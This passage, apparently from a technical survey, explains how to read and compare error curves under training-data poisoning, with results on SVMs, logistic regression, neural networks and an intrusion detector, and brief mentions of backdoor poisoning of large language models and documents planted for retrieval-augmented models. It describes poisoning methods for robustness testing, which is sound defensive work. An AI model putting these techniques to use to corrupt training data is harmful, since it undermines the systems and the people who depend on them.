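Lu and colleagues give an example with three clean points, two positives at −1 and 1 and a negative at 0. Logistic regression gives each point a two-thirds probability of being positive. Suppose the attacker wants a model that raises this to four-fifths. The formula gives τ ≈ 0.66, so one poisoned point (*r* = 0.33) can never produce that model. Two points (*r* = 0.67, or ε = 40%) can. If both are positives at 0, four of the five training points are positive, and the model learns a probability of four-fifths.

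But the clean model and the target label all three points positive, so they make the same mistakes. The threshold τ limits which parameters the attacker can reach, but it is a poor guide to how much error the attacker can cause. Halving a linear model's parameters makes it less confident without changing its predictions, and usually lowers τ. When Lu and colleagues halved a target for logistic regression on MNIST, τ fell from 1.15 to 0.54. With *r* = 3%, the attack aimed at the halved target lowered accuracy by 44 points, compared with 23 for the original.

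On a toy dataset with two features, the accuracy fell from 100% to 0% only when *r* reached τ. On image data, the damage began much earlier. Lu and colleagues made each target by directly altering a trained model's parameters, then searched for poison that would cancel the clean data's pull. The table gives the accuracy lost, in points:

| Learner and data | *r* = 3% (ε = 2.9%) | *r* = 10% (ε = 9.1%) | *r* = 100% (ε = 50%) | Target model | τ |
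|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression, MNIST | 23.0 | 63.8 | 67.0 | 70.9 | 1.15 |
| Three-layer network, MNIST | 6.1 | 9.8 | 12.1 | 20.0 | 2.48 |
| Convolutional network, MNIST | 9.6 | 20.1 | 23.8 | 24.8 | 0.98 |
| ResNet-18 network, CIFAR-10 | 13.7 | 16.4 | 18.3 | 21.7 | 1.29 |

These values of τ come from the two-class formula, which Lu and colleagues found more informative in practice. The limit they proved for ten classes is about four times lower, but the runs at 3% and 10% still fall below it. The attacks did a lot of damage without reaching their exact targets, so a tester shouldn't expect a bend in test error at τ.

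The threshold is more useful for diagnosing an attack. If the attack misses its target with an amount of poison below τ, a better search won't help, and the tester should try a less confident target. If it misses with an amount above τ, and the learner is a two-class linear model with no limits on the features, the search is the problem. Some learners have no threshold. With unrestricted data, an attacker can steer least-squares regression to any parameters using any amount of poison, however small, which is consistent with the method's breakdown point of zero.

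### A plateau

The logistic regression results level off after *r* = 10%, and ten times as much poison lowers accuracy by only three more points. This plateau results from the attack's target, a model that loses 70.9 points of accuracy. Once training got close to that model, the damage had little room to grow. With the halved target and *r* = 100%, accuracy fell by 79.6 points.

Limits on feature values can cause a plateau too. In the runs above, the poisoned images could contain pixel values that no real image has. When Lu and colleagues clipped the values to the range of the clean images, the loss for logistic regression levelled off at 27 to 29 points instead of 64 to 67. An attack designed for the clipped range might do more damage than one clipped afterwards, so the lower plateau isn't necessarily the most damage that poisoning can do to the learner.

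A plateau may also reflect the class balance of the test set. Suppose 80% of the test emails are legitimate and 20% are spam. If an attack makes the filter accept every email, the error levels off at 20% even though the filter is useless. With two equal classes, a model that always gives the same answer has an error of 50%. A tester can detect this by plotting the error for each class separately.

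Separate curves also show changes that cancel out in the overall error. As the attacker relabelled more network attacks as harmless, the quantum classifier raised fewer false alarms but missed more real attacks, so its overall error understated the harm. Backdoor attacks can leave clean error almost flat by design. In *Empirical Evaluation of Data Poisoning Attacks in Supervised Learning* (2026), backdoor attacks on MNIST changed clean accuracy by at most 1.2 points but had a success rate of at least 96%.

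### A dip

A worst-case curve cannot fall if the attacker may use less than the full budget, since a larger budget still allows every smaller attack. Suya and colleagues proved that this usually holds even if the attacker must use the whole budget. If an attacker has added 30 poisoned points to 1,000 clean ones and must add 30 more, they can add about 29 ordinary-looking points and one poisoned one. This keeps the proportions of the training set the same, so the learner fits the same model. The argument requires a large dataset and an attacker who may add ordinary-looking points.

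A dip in a measured curve therefore points to noise or a failed search. On Enron, several of the attacks that Suya and colleagues tested did worse with more poison. They took this as a sign that the attacks were not optimal, although better tuning might have removed the dips. The Dogfish results also dip slightly, from 21.0% to 20.5%, between *r* = 0.9% and 1%.

To find the cause of a dip in the curve, the tester can take the poison from before the dip and test it at the larger budget, leaving the extra points unused. If the error returns to its earlier level, the search missed a better poison. If it doesn't, the earlier high value may have been luck. The tester can also replace each value on the curve with the highest value so far, but this tends to select runs that were high by chance. It is safer to choose the best poison on validation data and then measure its effect on a fresh test set.

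If the test error dips below its value with no poisoning, the poisoned points may have corrected a badly placed threshold. A worst-case attacker would have left those points out.

### The spread between runs

Biggio and colleagues attributed the wide spread of their SVM curves to their small training and validation sets, and the size of the test set supports this explanation. With about 2,000 test images and an error near 17%, the choice of test images contributes a standard error of less than one percentage point. A much wider spread must come mainly from the training and validation data and the attacks built on them.

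A narrow spread may only mean that the tester varied little. Suya and colleagues reported no error bars because different random seeds gave almost identical results, as expected for linear models, whose training reliably finds the same minimum. But changing the seed doesn't change the dataset, so the agreement doesn't show how the curve would look on freshly collected data.

The spread can also shrink as the damage grows. The quantum classifier's accuracy varied by more than eight points between initialisations at the lower poisoning rates, too much to tell whether the poison had affected clean accuracy. At the highest rate, all five runs were within 0.8 points of each other.

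Averaging over runs can hide a sharp rise in test error. Suppose the error jumps from 10% to 50% in each of ten runs, but at a different poisoning fraction between 5% and 15% each time. The mean would climb gradually across that interval, even though no single run has that shape. The band around the mean would be wide in the middle of the interval and narrow at both ends. When a curve shows this pattern, plotting the individual runs can reveal whether each one contains a jump.

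### Data that keep the curve flat

With the same learner and the same attacks, Suya and colleagues found steep curves on some datasets and nearly flat ones on others. They traced the difference to three quantities, all measured along the direction in which the SVM's score changes:

- the separation, which is the distance between the averages of the two classes
- the standard deviation within the classes
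- the size of the permitted set, which is the distance between the most extreme positions where the attacker may put poison

The value of ε at which the one-dimensional learner swaps sides depends on the attacker's range and the positions of the class centres. With the original settings, it swapped at ε = 21%. If the attacker can place points between −10 and 10 instead of −5 and 5, it swaps at 13%. If the range stays at −5 to 5 but the class centres are at −2 and 2, it swaps at 33%.

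For general data, Suya and colleagues proved an upper bound on the error with the same form as Steinhardt and colleagues' bound. The error is at most the clean model's average loss on clean data plus *r* times a loss that grows with the size of the permitted set. The first term is smaller when the classes are well separated and compact.

Their measurements for linear SVMs at *r* = 3% fit this explanation. The table gives the separation divided by each of the other two quantities, so higher values should mean a flatter curve. The slope is the average slope from ε = 0 to 2.9%.

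| Dataset | Clean error | Rise, in points | Slope | Separation ÷ standard deviation | Separation ÷ size of permitted set |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 1 and 7 | 1.2% | 2.4 | 0.8 | 6.25 | 0.23 |
| MNIST, 6 and 9 | 0.3% | 2.7 | 0.9 | 6.92 | 0.24 |
| Adult | 21.5% | 3.2 | 1.1 | 9.65 | 0.33 |
| MNIST, 4 and 9 | 4.3% | 6.6 | 2.3 | 4.44 | 0.14 |
| Dogfish | 0.8% | 7.9 | 2.7 | 5.14 | 0.05 |
| Enron | 2.9% | 31.9 | 11.0 | 1.18 | 0.01 |
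| Enron, filtered | 0.2% | 33.1 | 11.4 | 1.18 | 0.01 |

The Dogfish rise is much smaller than the 31 points on the test images alone because Suya and colleagues also included errors on the training images. Adult fits the pattern only because they calculated the ratios from test points that the clean model classified correctly. Across all of Adult's test points, the separation is only 1.45 standard deviations.

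Suya and colleagues acknowledge that seven datasets can show only a correlation, so they also altered one dataset directly. In the images of 1s and 7s, poisoning raised error by 2.4 points when poisoned pixels could range from 0 to 1, and by 15.6 points when they could range from 0 to 10. Images with pixel values above 1 are impossible, but the clean data and the learner stayed the same. In another test, they replaced images far from the decision boundary with copies of images close to it, and the rise in error grew to 8.1 points.

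A developer may be able to flatten the curve by choosing better features. Suya and colleagues trained linear classifiers to distinguish trucks from ships, using features from neural networks. The longer a network had trained on clean images, the less damage the poison did.

Even for 1s and 7s, the flat curve doesn't prove the learner is robust. At *r* = 3%, the best attack reached an error of 3.6%, while the calculated ceiling was 20.1%. Suya and colleagues suspect the ceiling is too high, but a stronger attack could also close part of the gap.

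### Curves for neural networks

Changing the attack can change the shape of a neural network's curve. On ResNet-18, TGDA, an attack from 2022, lowered accuracy by 5.5 points at *r* = 3%, 6.3 at 10% and 17.2 at 100%. The newer attack by Lu and colleagues lowered it by 13.7, 16.4 and 18.3 points at the same values of *r*. Under TGDA, the network seems to withstand moderate poisoning but lose much more accuracy at high *r*. Under the newer attack, most of the loss has occurred by *r* = 3%, and the curve then flattens. The losses are similar at 100%, so a tester who measured only there would miss the difference in shape.

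The dataset properties that explain linear learners' curves are also less helpful when the networks differ. Suya and colleagues noted that error rose more for CIFAR-10 with a ResNet-18 than for MNIST with a small convolutional network, although those properties predict that the CIFAR-10 setup should be harder to poison.

Some more recent measurements show accuracy declining gradually. In *Dirty and Clean-Label attack detection using GAN discriminators* (2025), an image classifier's test accuracy fell as the number of poisoned training images grew, and fell further when the attacker altered the images more strongly. Accuracy declined steadily on the classes the attacker hadn't targeted and less steadily on the targeted class. The paper limits these results to the kind of alteration it tested.

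*Detecting and Preventing Data Poisoning Attacks on AI Models* (2025) reports that poisoning raised a ResNet50 network's error on CIFAR-10 from 7.7% to 34.9%. These two measurements don't show whether the error was still climbing steeply or had already levelled off. The sharp jump in the 2026 experiment came from a quantum classifier with a small training set, so it is weak evidence about ordinary networks. The gradual rise has reappeared since 2025, but these results don't settle whether the early plateaus of 2023 would too.

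## Comparing learners by their curves

A designer choosing between two learners can plot their curves on the same axes. One learner *dominates* the other over a range of poisoning fractions if its error is never higher in that range and is lower for at least one fraction in it. The curves *cross* if each learner has the lower error at some fraction.

If learner A dominates learner B, the designer can choose A without estimating the poisoning fraction. If the curves cross, the choice depends on whether the real fraction will be above or below the crossing, so the designer has to estimate how much of the training data an attacker could control. The designer also has to decide how much accuracy on clean data to give up for protection against an attack that may not happen.

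Whether one learner dominates another depends on the range of poisoning fractions considered. In the example with two overlapping classes, the median rule has a lower error than the mean rule at every fraction above zero until about ε = 33%. Near that point, the median rule's error rises sharply and the curves cross. A designer who can rule out larger fractions can therefore treat the median rule as dominant.

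Those two curves are exact, but most measured curves are only lower bounds on the worst case. Suppose that at ε = 5% an attack raises A's error to 8% and B's to 12%. A better attack might raise A's error to 20% and leave B's at 12%. To prove that A is better in the worst case, the designer needs a certified curve for A that lies below the measured curve for B. If A's certified error is 10%, no permitted attack can raise A's error above 10%, while a known attack already raises B's to 12%. Few learners have useful certificates, so most comparisons assume that the attacks were about equally close to the worst case for both learners.

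In 2014 Biggio and colleagues compared eight linear spam filters, each an SVM or logistic regression with 1,000, 2,000, 10,000 or 20,000 words as features. The simulated attacker edited finished spam rather than the training data, inserting or disguising up to a set number of words. A linear filter adds up one weight per word, so the attacker does best by making the changes that lower the spam score most, and the tester can compute the worst case exactly. Poisoning attacks rarely have such a simple best strategy. Without an attack, the eight filters performed almost equally. Against this attacker and on these emails, logistic regression with 20,000 words did better than the others at every number of changed words.

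### An intrusion detector with two kernel settings

The network-traffic experiment in the same work compares two settings of one detector, and their curves cross almost immediately. The detector, a one-class SVM, trains only on normal traffic and scores each new packet by how well it fits that traffic. It represents each packet by the frequencies of the 256 possible byte values in its content. An attacker can shuffle the bytes of a malicious packet, which destroys the intrusion but leaves the frequencies unchanged. If this harmless packet enters the training data, the detector can learn to treat the real intrusion as normal.

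The detector measures the similarity of two packets with a radial basis function (RBF) kernel:

similarity = exp(−γ × squared distance)

The setting γ controls how quickly similarity decreases with distance. Biggio and colleagues compared detectors with γ = 0.5 and γ = 0.01. Both were trained on the same 20,000 clean packets, with poison up to ε = 50%. The test set contained 20,000 legitimate packets and all 205 intrusions.

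The detector raises an alarm when a packet's score crosses a threshold set by the operator. A stricter threshold catches more intrusions but also flags more legitimate packets. The *ROC curve* plots the share of intrusions caught against the share of legitimate packets flagged at every threshold, so the area under it measures performance without depending on a single threshold. Biggio and colleagues used only the area up to a false-alarm rate of 10%, because false alarms are especially harmful in this application. (In their test set, a 10% rate would mean 2,000 false alarms.) This partial area is 0.1 for a perfect detector and 0.005 for one that scores packets at random, so the security evaluation curves fall as the detector gets worse.

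Without poison, the detector with γ = 0.5 performed slightly better than the one with γ = 0.01. Its performance dropped suddenly under poisoning, and by about ε = 1% it was the worse of the two. The detector with γ = 0.01 performed almost as well as on clean data until the poison exceeded 30% of the training set, and then declined only very slightly.

The width of the kernel explains the difference. With γ = 0.5, similarity falls to one half at a distance of 1.2, compared with 8.3 for γ = 0.01. A narrow kernel makes the detector's score peak around individual training packets, including poisoned ones. The poisoned packets have the same features as the intrusions in the test set, so those intrusions fall on the peaks and score as normal. Very little poison is enough. At ε = 1%, the training set contains about 202 poisoned packets, and that many random draws would include about 63% of the 205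 intrusions at least once.

With the wide kernel, the score is much smoother. The intrusions lie far from the legitimate traffic, and a few poisoned packets there hardly raise the score. Even at ε = 30%, when the attacker has inserted about 42 copies of each intrusion, the legitimate packets still largely determine what counts as normal.

Biggio and colleagues concluded that the designer should choose γ = 0.01, unless it is unrealistic for an attacker to inject more than 1% of the training data. The choice is easy here because the wide kernel performs only slightly worse on clean data and much better once a small fraction of the data is poisoned. But they attacked both settings with the same poison, copies of the intrusions, which is particularly effective against a detector that memorises individual packets. An attack designed for the wide kernel might do more damage to it. The experiment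 therefore shows that γ = 0.5 is fragile, but gives weaker evidence that γ = 0.01 is robust. An intermediate value might also have been better than both, since they chose only two values to make the contrast clear.

### Linear learners and neural networks

Muñoz-González and colleagues crafted poison for each learner separately. Their spam and malware experiments compared a neural network with one hidden layer of ten neurons to two linear learners, logistic regression and Adaline, which minimises squared error. On the spam data, the network seemed the most robust. When the attacker controlled 15% of the training set, the network's error was five points lower than that of the linear learners.

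The malware data consisted of 530 samples of ransomware, which encrypts a victim's files and demands payment, and 549 harmless programs. On these data the network seemed as vulnerable as the linear learners, although the training-set size and the attack method were the same. The ranking of learners may therefore differ between datasets, even in the same kind of application.

The network's advantage on spam may also be partly due to a weaker attack. Poisoning the network was a harder optimisation problem, and the attack had to trace 200 parameter updates, compared with 100 for logistic regression and 80 for Adaline. If the search came less close to the worst case for the network, part of the five-point difference comes from the weaker attack rather than from greater robustness.

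Testing several learners on the same poisoned points can distort their ranking in either direction. Such points transferred poorly between the network and the linear learners, so crafting them all against one learner tends to make that learner look worst.

Muñoz-González and colleagues trained logistic regression and a convolutional network, a type of neural network designed for images, on 1,000 images of the handwritten digits 1, 5 and 6, then added ten poisoned images (ε = 1%). The error of logistic regression rose from 2% to 4.3% with crafted images, but only to 2.1% with random label flips. The network's error rose slightly, but not significantly. Poison made for logistic regression had no effect on the network, and poison made for the network did about as much damage to logistic regression as random label flips.

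The poisoned images made for the network looked identical to the originals. Muñoz-González and colleagues suggest that the shape of the network's decision function may explain this. Another possibility is that the search stopped before finding much better poison, since the researchers made only two passes over the ten images. They described the test as a proof of concept, not a systematic evaluation.

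A later attack, published by Lu, Kamath and Yu in 2023, clearly damaged a network of this kind, a convolutional network trained on all ten digits, though it damaged logistic regression more at every amount of poison they reported. Their figures are drops from each learner's starting accuracy, so a designer would have to add the clean errors before checking for dominance. The learners are also small by current standards, so their order doesn't show how the much larger models of 2026 would rank.

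### Learners that select features

Error curves can look similar for learners that respond to poison quite differently. Xiao, Biggio and colleagues (2015), in *Is Feature Selection Secure against Training Data Poisoning?*, compared three linear learners that differ in how they penalise large weights:

- LASSO penalises the sum of the weights' absolute values (an L1 penalty), which sets many weights to exactly zero and so selects a small set of features.
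- Ridge regression penalises the sum of the squared weights (an L2 penalty), which shrinks the weights but spreads them over more features.
- The elastic net combines the two penalties, in equal proportions in this experiment.

The task was to detect malicious PDF files from their counts of 114 keywords. In each of five runs, Xiao and colleagues trained on 300 files and tested on 5,000. They added up to 75 poisoned examples (ε = 20%) and adjusted them one at a time in repeated passes, so they could still change earlier examples after adding later ones. They capped each keyword count at 20, because an attacker who could repeat a keyword without limit could influence training arbitrarily.

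LASSO's error rose from 2% to 20%. The errors of ridge and the elastic net rose slightly less, and Xiao and colleagues describe these two learners as slightly more robust. Random label flips increased error much less for all three learners.

The effect on feature selection was more striking. Xiao and colleagues took the *k* features with the largest weights before and after poisoning and compared the two sets with Kuncheva's stability index:

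index = (*cd* − *k*²)/(*k*(*d* − *k*))

Here *c* is the number of features the two sets share and *d* is the total number of features. The index corrects for the overlap expected by chance. If a learner picks 30 of 114 features, two random sets of that size share about eight, which gives an index of about 0. Sharing 19 gives 0.5, and sharing all 30 gives 1.

The index fell quickly towards zero for LASSO and the elastic net. With less than 5% poison, the features LASSO chose matched its choice on clean data little better than random features would. Ridge was more stable. Xiao and colleagues suggest this is because it spreads the weights more evenly, so each training point has less influence on the selection.

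A designer who needs only a classifier might see little reason to prefer ridge, but for an analyst who uses the selected keywords to understand how malicious files work, LASSO is a much worse choice than its error curve suggests. LASSO is known for robustness because keeping few features reduces the effect of random variation in the data. A poisoner, however, changes the data systematically in one direction, and a model that depends on few features can be easier to manipulate.

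The results barely changed when the attacker didn't know the training data and instead crafted the poison on 300 other files from the same source. Keeping the training set secret would have offered little protection in this case, and the comparison between learners didn't depend on the attacker having access to that set.

### Letting the learner retune its settings

Xiao and colleagues chose a good regularisation strength λ for each learner but kept it constant as the fraction of poisoned training points increased. Carnerero-Cano and colleagues criticise keeping λ constant as too pessimistic.

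The average of 100 numbers shows what is at stake. Suppose 99 clean numbers have an average of 2, and the attacker adds the number 1,000. The ordinary average rises to about 12. Now suppose the learner adds a penalty of λ*w*² to the sum of squared distances that it minimises. Its estimate becomes:

*w* = (sum of the numbers)/(100 + λ)

With λ = 100, the estimate is about 6, so the penalty removes more than half of the damage. But on the 99 clean numbers alone, the same penalty would lower the estimate from 2 to about 1. λ = 0 is better on clean data and λ = 100 is better under this attack, so the error curves for these two fixed settings cross. A learner that can check its estimate against trusted numbers could choose λ = 0 without poison and λ = 499 with it, and its estimate would be 2 in both cases.

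Real learners have many parameters, so a single λ can't undo the damage so neatly. Carnerero-Cano and colleagues tested how much λ helps on three pairs of image classes: the digits 0 and 8, trousers and pullovers, and aeroplanes and frogs. They trained logistic regression on 5,000 images and replaced up to 1,750 of them with poison (ε = 35%), in steps of 350. They crafted a separate attack for each way of setting λ, averaged the results over ten random splits, and ran the comparison with both L1 and L2 penalties.

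| How the developer sets λ | Without poison | As poison increases |
|---|---|---|
| No regularisation | Low error | Error rises sharply |
| Cross-validation on clean data, then fixed | Low error | Error rises sharply |
| Very high and fixed | Higher error, especially for aeroplanes and frogs | Error rises moderately |
| Retuned on trusted data at each fraction | About the same as no regularisation | Error rises moderately, ending close to the very high setting |

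A tester who tuned the regularisation strength λ only once, on clean data, would conclude that regularisation offers little protection. Retuning λ as the poison increases avoids most of the trade-off between clean accuracy and robustness that a fixed λ imposes. But the chosen λ eventually levelled off, so regularisation could offset only a limited amount of poison.

The choice between fixed and retuned settings also affects the comparison between penalties. With fixed settings, Xiao and colleagues found that ridge was somewhat more robust than LASSO. When Carnerero-Cano and colleagues retuned λ, the L1 and L2 penalties gave similar protection. The two experiments used different data and losses, so retuning may not be the only reason the results differ.

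Retuning requires trusted images, which the fixed learners don't use. The developer had 500 for the first two tasks and 1,000 for the third. More trusted data didn't always help, because the attacker also knew these images and could use them to craft better poison. With retuning, a smaller trusted set gave a lower test error for the digits and the clothing, while a larger one did so for aeroplanes and frogs. Regularisation reduced the damage in all these tests, particularly when the attack was strong.

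Such a comparison should also include a learner trained only on the trusted examples. Its curve is flat if the attacker can see those examples but can't change them. The curve may start higher because this learner has less data. But wherever it lies below the retuned learner's curve, the developer would do better to discard the untrusted data.

Part of the retuned learner's improvement could come from facing a weaker attack. The attacker has to find poison that works while λ changes in response, and the search method can end at a poor solution. The benefit of regularisation also may not extend to learners that filter their training data. Carnerero-Cano and colleagues note that stronger regularisation seemed to make outlier filters less effective in some of the experiments by Koh, Steinhardt and Liang.

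A single λ may be too crude for a neural network. Carnerero-Cano and colleagues found that poison could affect the later layers more strongly, and that using a separate λ for each layer can reduce the damage. A designer who compares a network with a linear learner should therefore decide in advance how much tuning each one gets.

### Making the comparison fair

The tester should craft an attack for each learner and then try every set of poison on every learner. Suppose two learners give these errors at ε = 5%, in a made-up example:

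| Poison crafted for | Error of learner A | Error of learner B |
|---|---|---|
| Learner A | 18% | 9% |
| Learner B | 11% | 16% |

B looks better by nine points with only the first poison set, but A looks better by five with only the second. Each learner's highest error is the best available lower bound on its worst case, and by that measure B is slightly ahead, with 16% against A's 18%. Occasionally a poison set made for another learner does the most damage, which suggests that the attack designed for the learner being tested needs a better search.

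The attacker's goal, knowledge and limits should be the same for both learners, since even small differences in the goal can matter. In the PDF experiment, the attacker tried to maximise each learner's full training criterion, including its penalty on the weights. The attacker's objective therefore differed slightly between LASSO and ridge, although the reported error was the same measure for both. Maximising the same validation loss for every learner would be cleaner.

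The choice of goal can also determine whether a curve shows a weakness. When Muñoz-González and colleagues designed an attack to make logistic regression classify 8s as 3s, poisoning less than 4% of the training points raised the error on 8s from about 20% to 50%. If 8s make up a tenth of the test images, that adds only about three points to the overall error. A plot of overall error alone could therefore show almost no difference between a learner that resists this attack and one that doesn't.

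Giving two attacks equal search effort is harder than giving them equal limits. If both get the same number of steps, the one with the easier optimisation problem may finish while the other is still improving. With equal computing time, the attack on the slower learner gets fewer attempts. A practical approach is to keep adding steps and new starting points for each learner until its error stops rising noticeably, and to report how much work that took. The restarts in the SVM attacks showed that a difference in search effort can easily affect test error more than a difference between learners does.

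Both learners should also train and test on the same splits. Some splits are harder than others, and subtracting one learner's error from the other's within each split largely cancels this variation. Suppose each learner's error has a standard deviation of 3 points between splits, but the difference between them has a standard deviation of only 1 point. With ten shared splits, the standard error of the average difference is about 0.3 points. If each learner had its own ten splits, it would be about 1.3 points, which is too large to reliably detect a real difference of one point.

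A crossing is easier to judge from a plot of this difference against ε, with its own band, than from two overlapping curves. Where the band includes zero, the data don't show which learner is better. A crossing is therefore usually an interval, and its width depends on the number of splits and on how finely the tester spaced the poisoning fractions. If the interval runs from 2% to 6% and the designer expects about 4% poison, the designer can't choose a learner from the curves and may reasonably decide by clean accuracy or cost.

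## What a comparison at fixed fractions leaves out

Papers often replace the curve with a table of each learner's error at a single poisoning fraction, such as 5%, or at two or three. *Online AutoML* (2026), which tests a defence for classifiers that monitor networks of connected devices, prints results for 0%, 40% and 100% manipulated training data and puts the rest in an online repository. It calls 40% a mild attack, although the survey *Wild Patterns Reloaded* used "medium" only for fractions up to 30%. The paper therefore prints no results for the poisoning fractions to which an outside attacker would normally be limited.

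The most obvious advantage of comparing learners at fixed fractions is that it requires fewer attacks than measuring a full curve. If the tester crafts new poison at each fraction, comparing ten learners on ten splits takes 100 attacks at one fraction and 1,000 at ten.

A shared fraction also makes results easier to reproduce and compare. Abad, Krček and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, reviewed 183 papers on backdoor defences and found the set-ups so inconsistent that they called fair comparison nearly impossible. In more than 3,000 experiments of their own, a defence's effectiveness varied substantially with the set-up. Always testing at 5% would remove one source of variation.

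Researchers can also choose the fraction by estimating how much of the data an attacker could poison. *Backdooring Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) explains that earlier work on backdoors mostly used 5% or less because an outsider who must avoid alerting the model's builder can poison only a small share of the data. A malicious builder has no such limit, so the paper also tests high fractions.

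A certified error at a single fraction is enough when the designer knows that no attacker can exceed that fraction. If the limit is 5% and the error must stay below 10%, a certified error of 8% at that limit meets the requirement, because it also covers every smaller fraction. Relying on a single fraction causes problems when the designer isn't sure about the 5% limit, or uses a ranking measured there to choose a learner for other conditions.

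### Two invented learners

Suppose learner A's error is 4% without poison and rises by 0.8 percentage points for each percentage point of poison. Learner B's error is 2% when poison makes up at most 6% of the training set, and 20% above that. These numbers are invented, and we assume both curves show the exact worst-case error, so neither noise nor a weak attack affects the comparison.

| Poisoning fraction (ε) | Error of A | Error of B | Lower error |
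|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 4% | 2% | B |
| 5% | 8% | 2% | B |
| 6% | 8.8% | 2% | B |
| 7% | 9.6% | 20% | A |
| 10% | 12% | 20% | A |
| 25% | 24% | 20% | B |

Researchers who tested only at 5% would correctly measure a six-point advantage for B and recommend it, while those who tested only at 10% would correctly measure an eight-point advantage for A and recommend that instead.

Neither paper would show how much the choice between A and B depends on the estimate of the poisoned fraction. If a designer expects 5% poison and gets 7%, A's error is 9.6% instead of 8%, while B's is 20% instead of 2%. A designer with only a rough estimate of the fraction might therefore reasonably prefer A, even if 5% seems most likely.

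### Crossings and bends between the measured fractions

Measuring at a second fraction may not reveal the crossing. If the tester measures at 5% and 25%, B has the lower error at both and seems better throughout, but A has the lower error between 6% and 20%. A table that starts at 5% can also miss a crossing at a lower fraction, such as the one at about 1% between the intrusion detector's two kernel settings.

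If the tester measures only at 5% and 10%, they can tell that the winner changes between those fractions, but not where. Drawing straight lines between the measurements would put the crossing at about 7.1%. A designer who relied on that estimate and expected 6.5% poison would choose B and get an error of 20% instead of 9.2%.

Researchers have examined the same problem for attacks on finished models, where strength is the size of the change to an input. *Adversarial Robustness Curves* (2019) proposed plotting the whole curve instead of measuring at single strengths. Risse, Göpfert and Göpfert (2020), in *How to compare adversarial robustness of classifiers from a global perspective*, looked at 22 conference papers and found that 12 gave results for only one strength, while five considered a wide range.

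Risse and colleagues then compared image classifiers trained by different robust methods on CIFAR-10. The attacker could change each colour value by up to 1, 4 or 8 steps out of 255:

| Training method | Error at 1 step | Error at 4 steps | Error at 8 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training (AT) | 38% | 68% | 92% |
| Robust loss (KW) | 43% | 57% | 73% |
| Margin regularisation with AT | 42% | 63% | 84% |
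| Margin regularisation for several distance measures | 54% | 74% | 91% |

Adversarial training, which trains the model on attacked inputs, ranks first at one step and last at eight. All three strengths are within the range that papers on CIFAR-10 normally use, so any of them would have seemed a normal choice.

Risse and colleagues also proved that, for any two sets of attack strengths with no member in common, it is possible to construct data and two classifiers such that one classifier does better at every strength in the first set and worse at every strength in the second. Their proof concerns altered inputs and doesn't automatically apply to poisoning. Worst-case poisoning curves never fall, but two of them can still cross repeatedly. If one learner has errors of 3%, 6%, 7% and 10% at four increasing poisoning fractions, and another has errors of 4%, 5%, 8% and 9%, the learner with the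 lower error changes at every step.

Full curves take less computation to produce for attacks on trained models, which may be one reason the argument for reporting them has had less effect on poisoning research. If a tester finds the smallest change to each test image that causes an error, the sizes of those changes give the entire curve. A poisoning curve can't be computed this way, because each poisoned training set produces a different model.

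### Tuning to the test fraction

When everyone tests at the same attack strength, developers can end up optimising for it. Risse and colleagues saw a possible case of this in classifiers for handwritten digits and pictures of clothing. The curves changed slope at about the strength the models were trained to withstand, and the researchers suggested that the models may have overfitted to it.

The same could happen with poisoning. Suppose a filter always discards the most anomalous 5% of the training points. It might remove nearly all of a crude attack that poisons 5% of the points, but leave at least three-eighths of the same attack at 8%. A developer who adjusted the filter until it worked well at 5% could produce something like learner B without seeing the jump in error.

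### Clean error and the spread between runs

The error at 5% poisoning combines the error the learner would have made anyway with the damage from the attack. A's 8% is its original 4% plus four points of damage. A learner with an error of 8% both before and after the attack would have the same entry in the table, though the attack did no damage. A designer may care only about the total, but someone studying why one learner did better also needs the error at zero poisoning.

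Noise also makes the curves harder to compare, especially near a jump. If B's jump came just before 6% in five of ten runs and just after it in the other five, B's mean error at ε = 6% would be 11%, compared with 8.8% for A. The standard error of B's mean would be about three points, so the 2.2-point difference wouldn't establish that A is better on average.

Again, a narrow spread may mean only that little varied between runs. *Ranking Is Not Deciding* (2026) compares defences for systems that look up documents and pass them to a language model, where the attacker plants documents instead of training data. Its five random seeds produce almost the same candidate documents, so the spread across seeds is bound to be close to zero. The paper therefore resamples the 40 groups of test questions 1,000 times and calculates the difference between two defences each time. A poisoning tester could resample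 the data splits in the same way, keeping both learners' results from each split together. With only a few splits, though, the resulting interval would be unreliable.

### The minimum poisoning budget

Instead of fixing the poison and measuring the damage, a tester can fix the damage and look for the least poison that causes it. This minimum poisoning budget is

budget(*e*) = the smallest ε at which the worst-case error reaches *e*.

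A comparison at a fixed test error measures the fraction ε of training points the attacker must poison to reach that error. To reach an error of 10%, the attacker needs ε = 7.5% against A but only just over 6% against B, so A looks more robust. To reach 5%, the attacker needs 1.25% against A and still just over 6% against B, so B looks more robust. As with the mean and median rules, the ranking depends on the chosen level of damage. Here it changes at an error of 8.8%, which is A's error at the fraction where B's error jumps.

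The budget is still useful when the designer knows what level of error would make the system unusable. Two budgets can also reveal a jump that two error measurements would miss. B has the same budget for 5% error as for 15%, so its error must pass through both levels at once.

In practice the tester finds a budget by attacking, and the result is an upper bound, because a better attack might need less poison. Suya, Mahloujifar and colleagues (2020), in *Model-Targeted Poisoning Attacks with Provable Convergence*, designed an attack that suits this purpose. The attacker first chooses a bad target model. The attack then repeats three steps:

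1. Train a model on the clean data and the poison added so far.
2. Find the permitted point on which this model's loss exceeds the target's loss by the most.
3. Add that point to the poison.

The attacker can stop when the poisoning points run out, when the model is close enough to the target model, or when the error reaches the desired level. If the training loss is convex and suitably regularised, the trained model gets arbitrarily close to any target model that some training data could produce. The KKT attack, however, must be given the number of points in advance and rerun from scratch for each number.

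Suya and colleagues also derived a minimum for the poison that any attacker would need to produce a given model. Training picks the model with the lowest total loss. Suppose the target's loss on the clean data is 300 higher than a rival model's, and no permitted point can favour the target over the rival by more than 5. Then fewer than 60 poisoned points can't make up the difference, and training won't choose the target. Leaving out regularisation, the general formula is:

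number of points ≥ (target's clean loss − rival's clean loss)/(largest advantage one point can give the target)

Any rival gives a valid minimum, so the attack can try all the models it trained along the way and keep the highest result. These are the figures for linear SVMs, whose error without poison was 1.1% on the digits and 1.5% on Dogfish:

| Clean training data | Error when the attack stopped | Poisoned points used | ε | Proven minimum for the same model |
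|---|---|---|---|---|
| 13,007 images of 1s and 7s | 5.4% | 1,737 | 11.8% | 874 |
| 13,007 images of 1s and 7s | 9.8% | 5,458 | 29.6% | 3,850 |
| 13,007 images of 1s and 7s | 14.1% | 6,192 | 32.3% | 4,904 |
| 1,800 images of dogs and fish | 10.2% | 32 | 1.7% | 15 |
| 1,800 images of dogs and fish | 18.0% | 89 | 4.7% | 45 |
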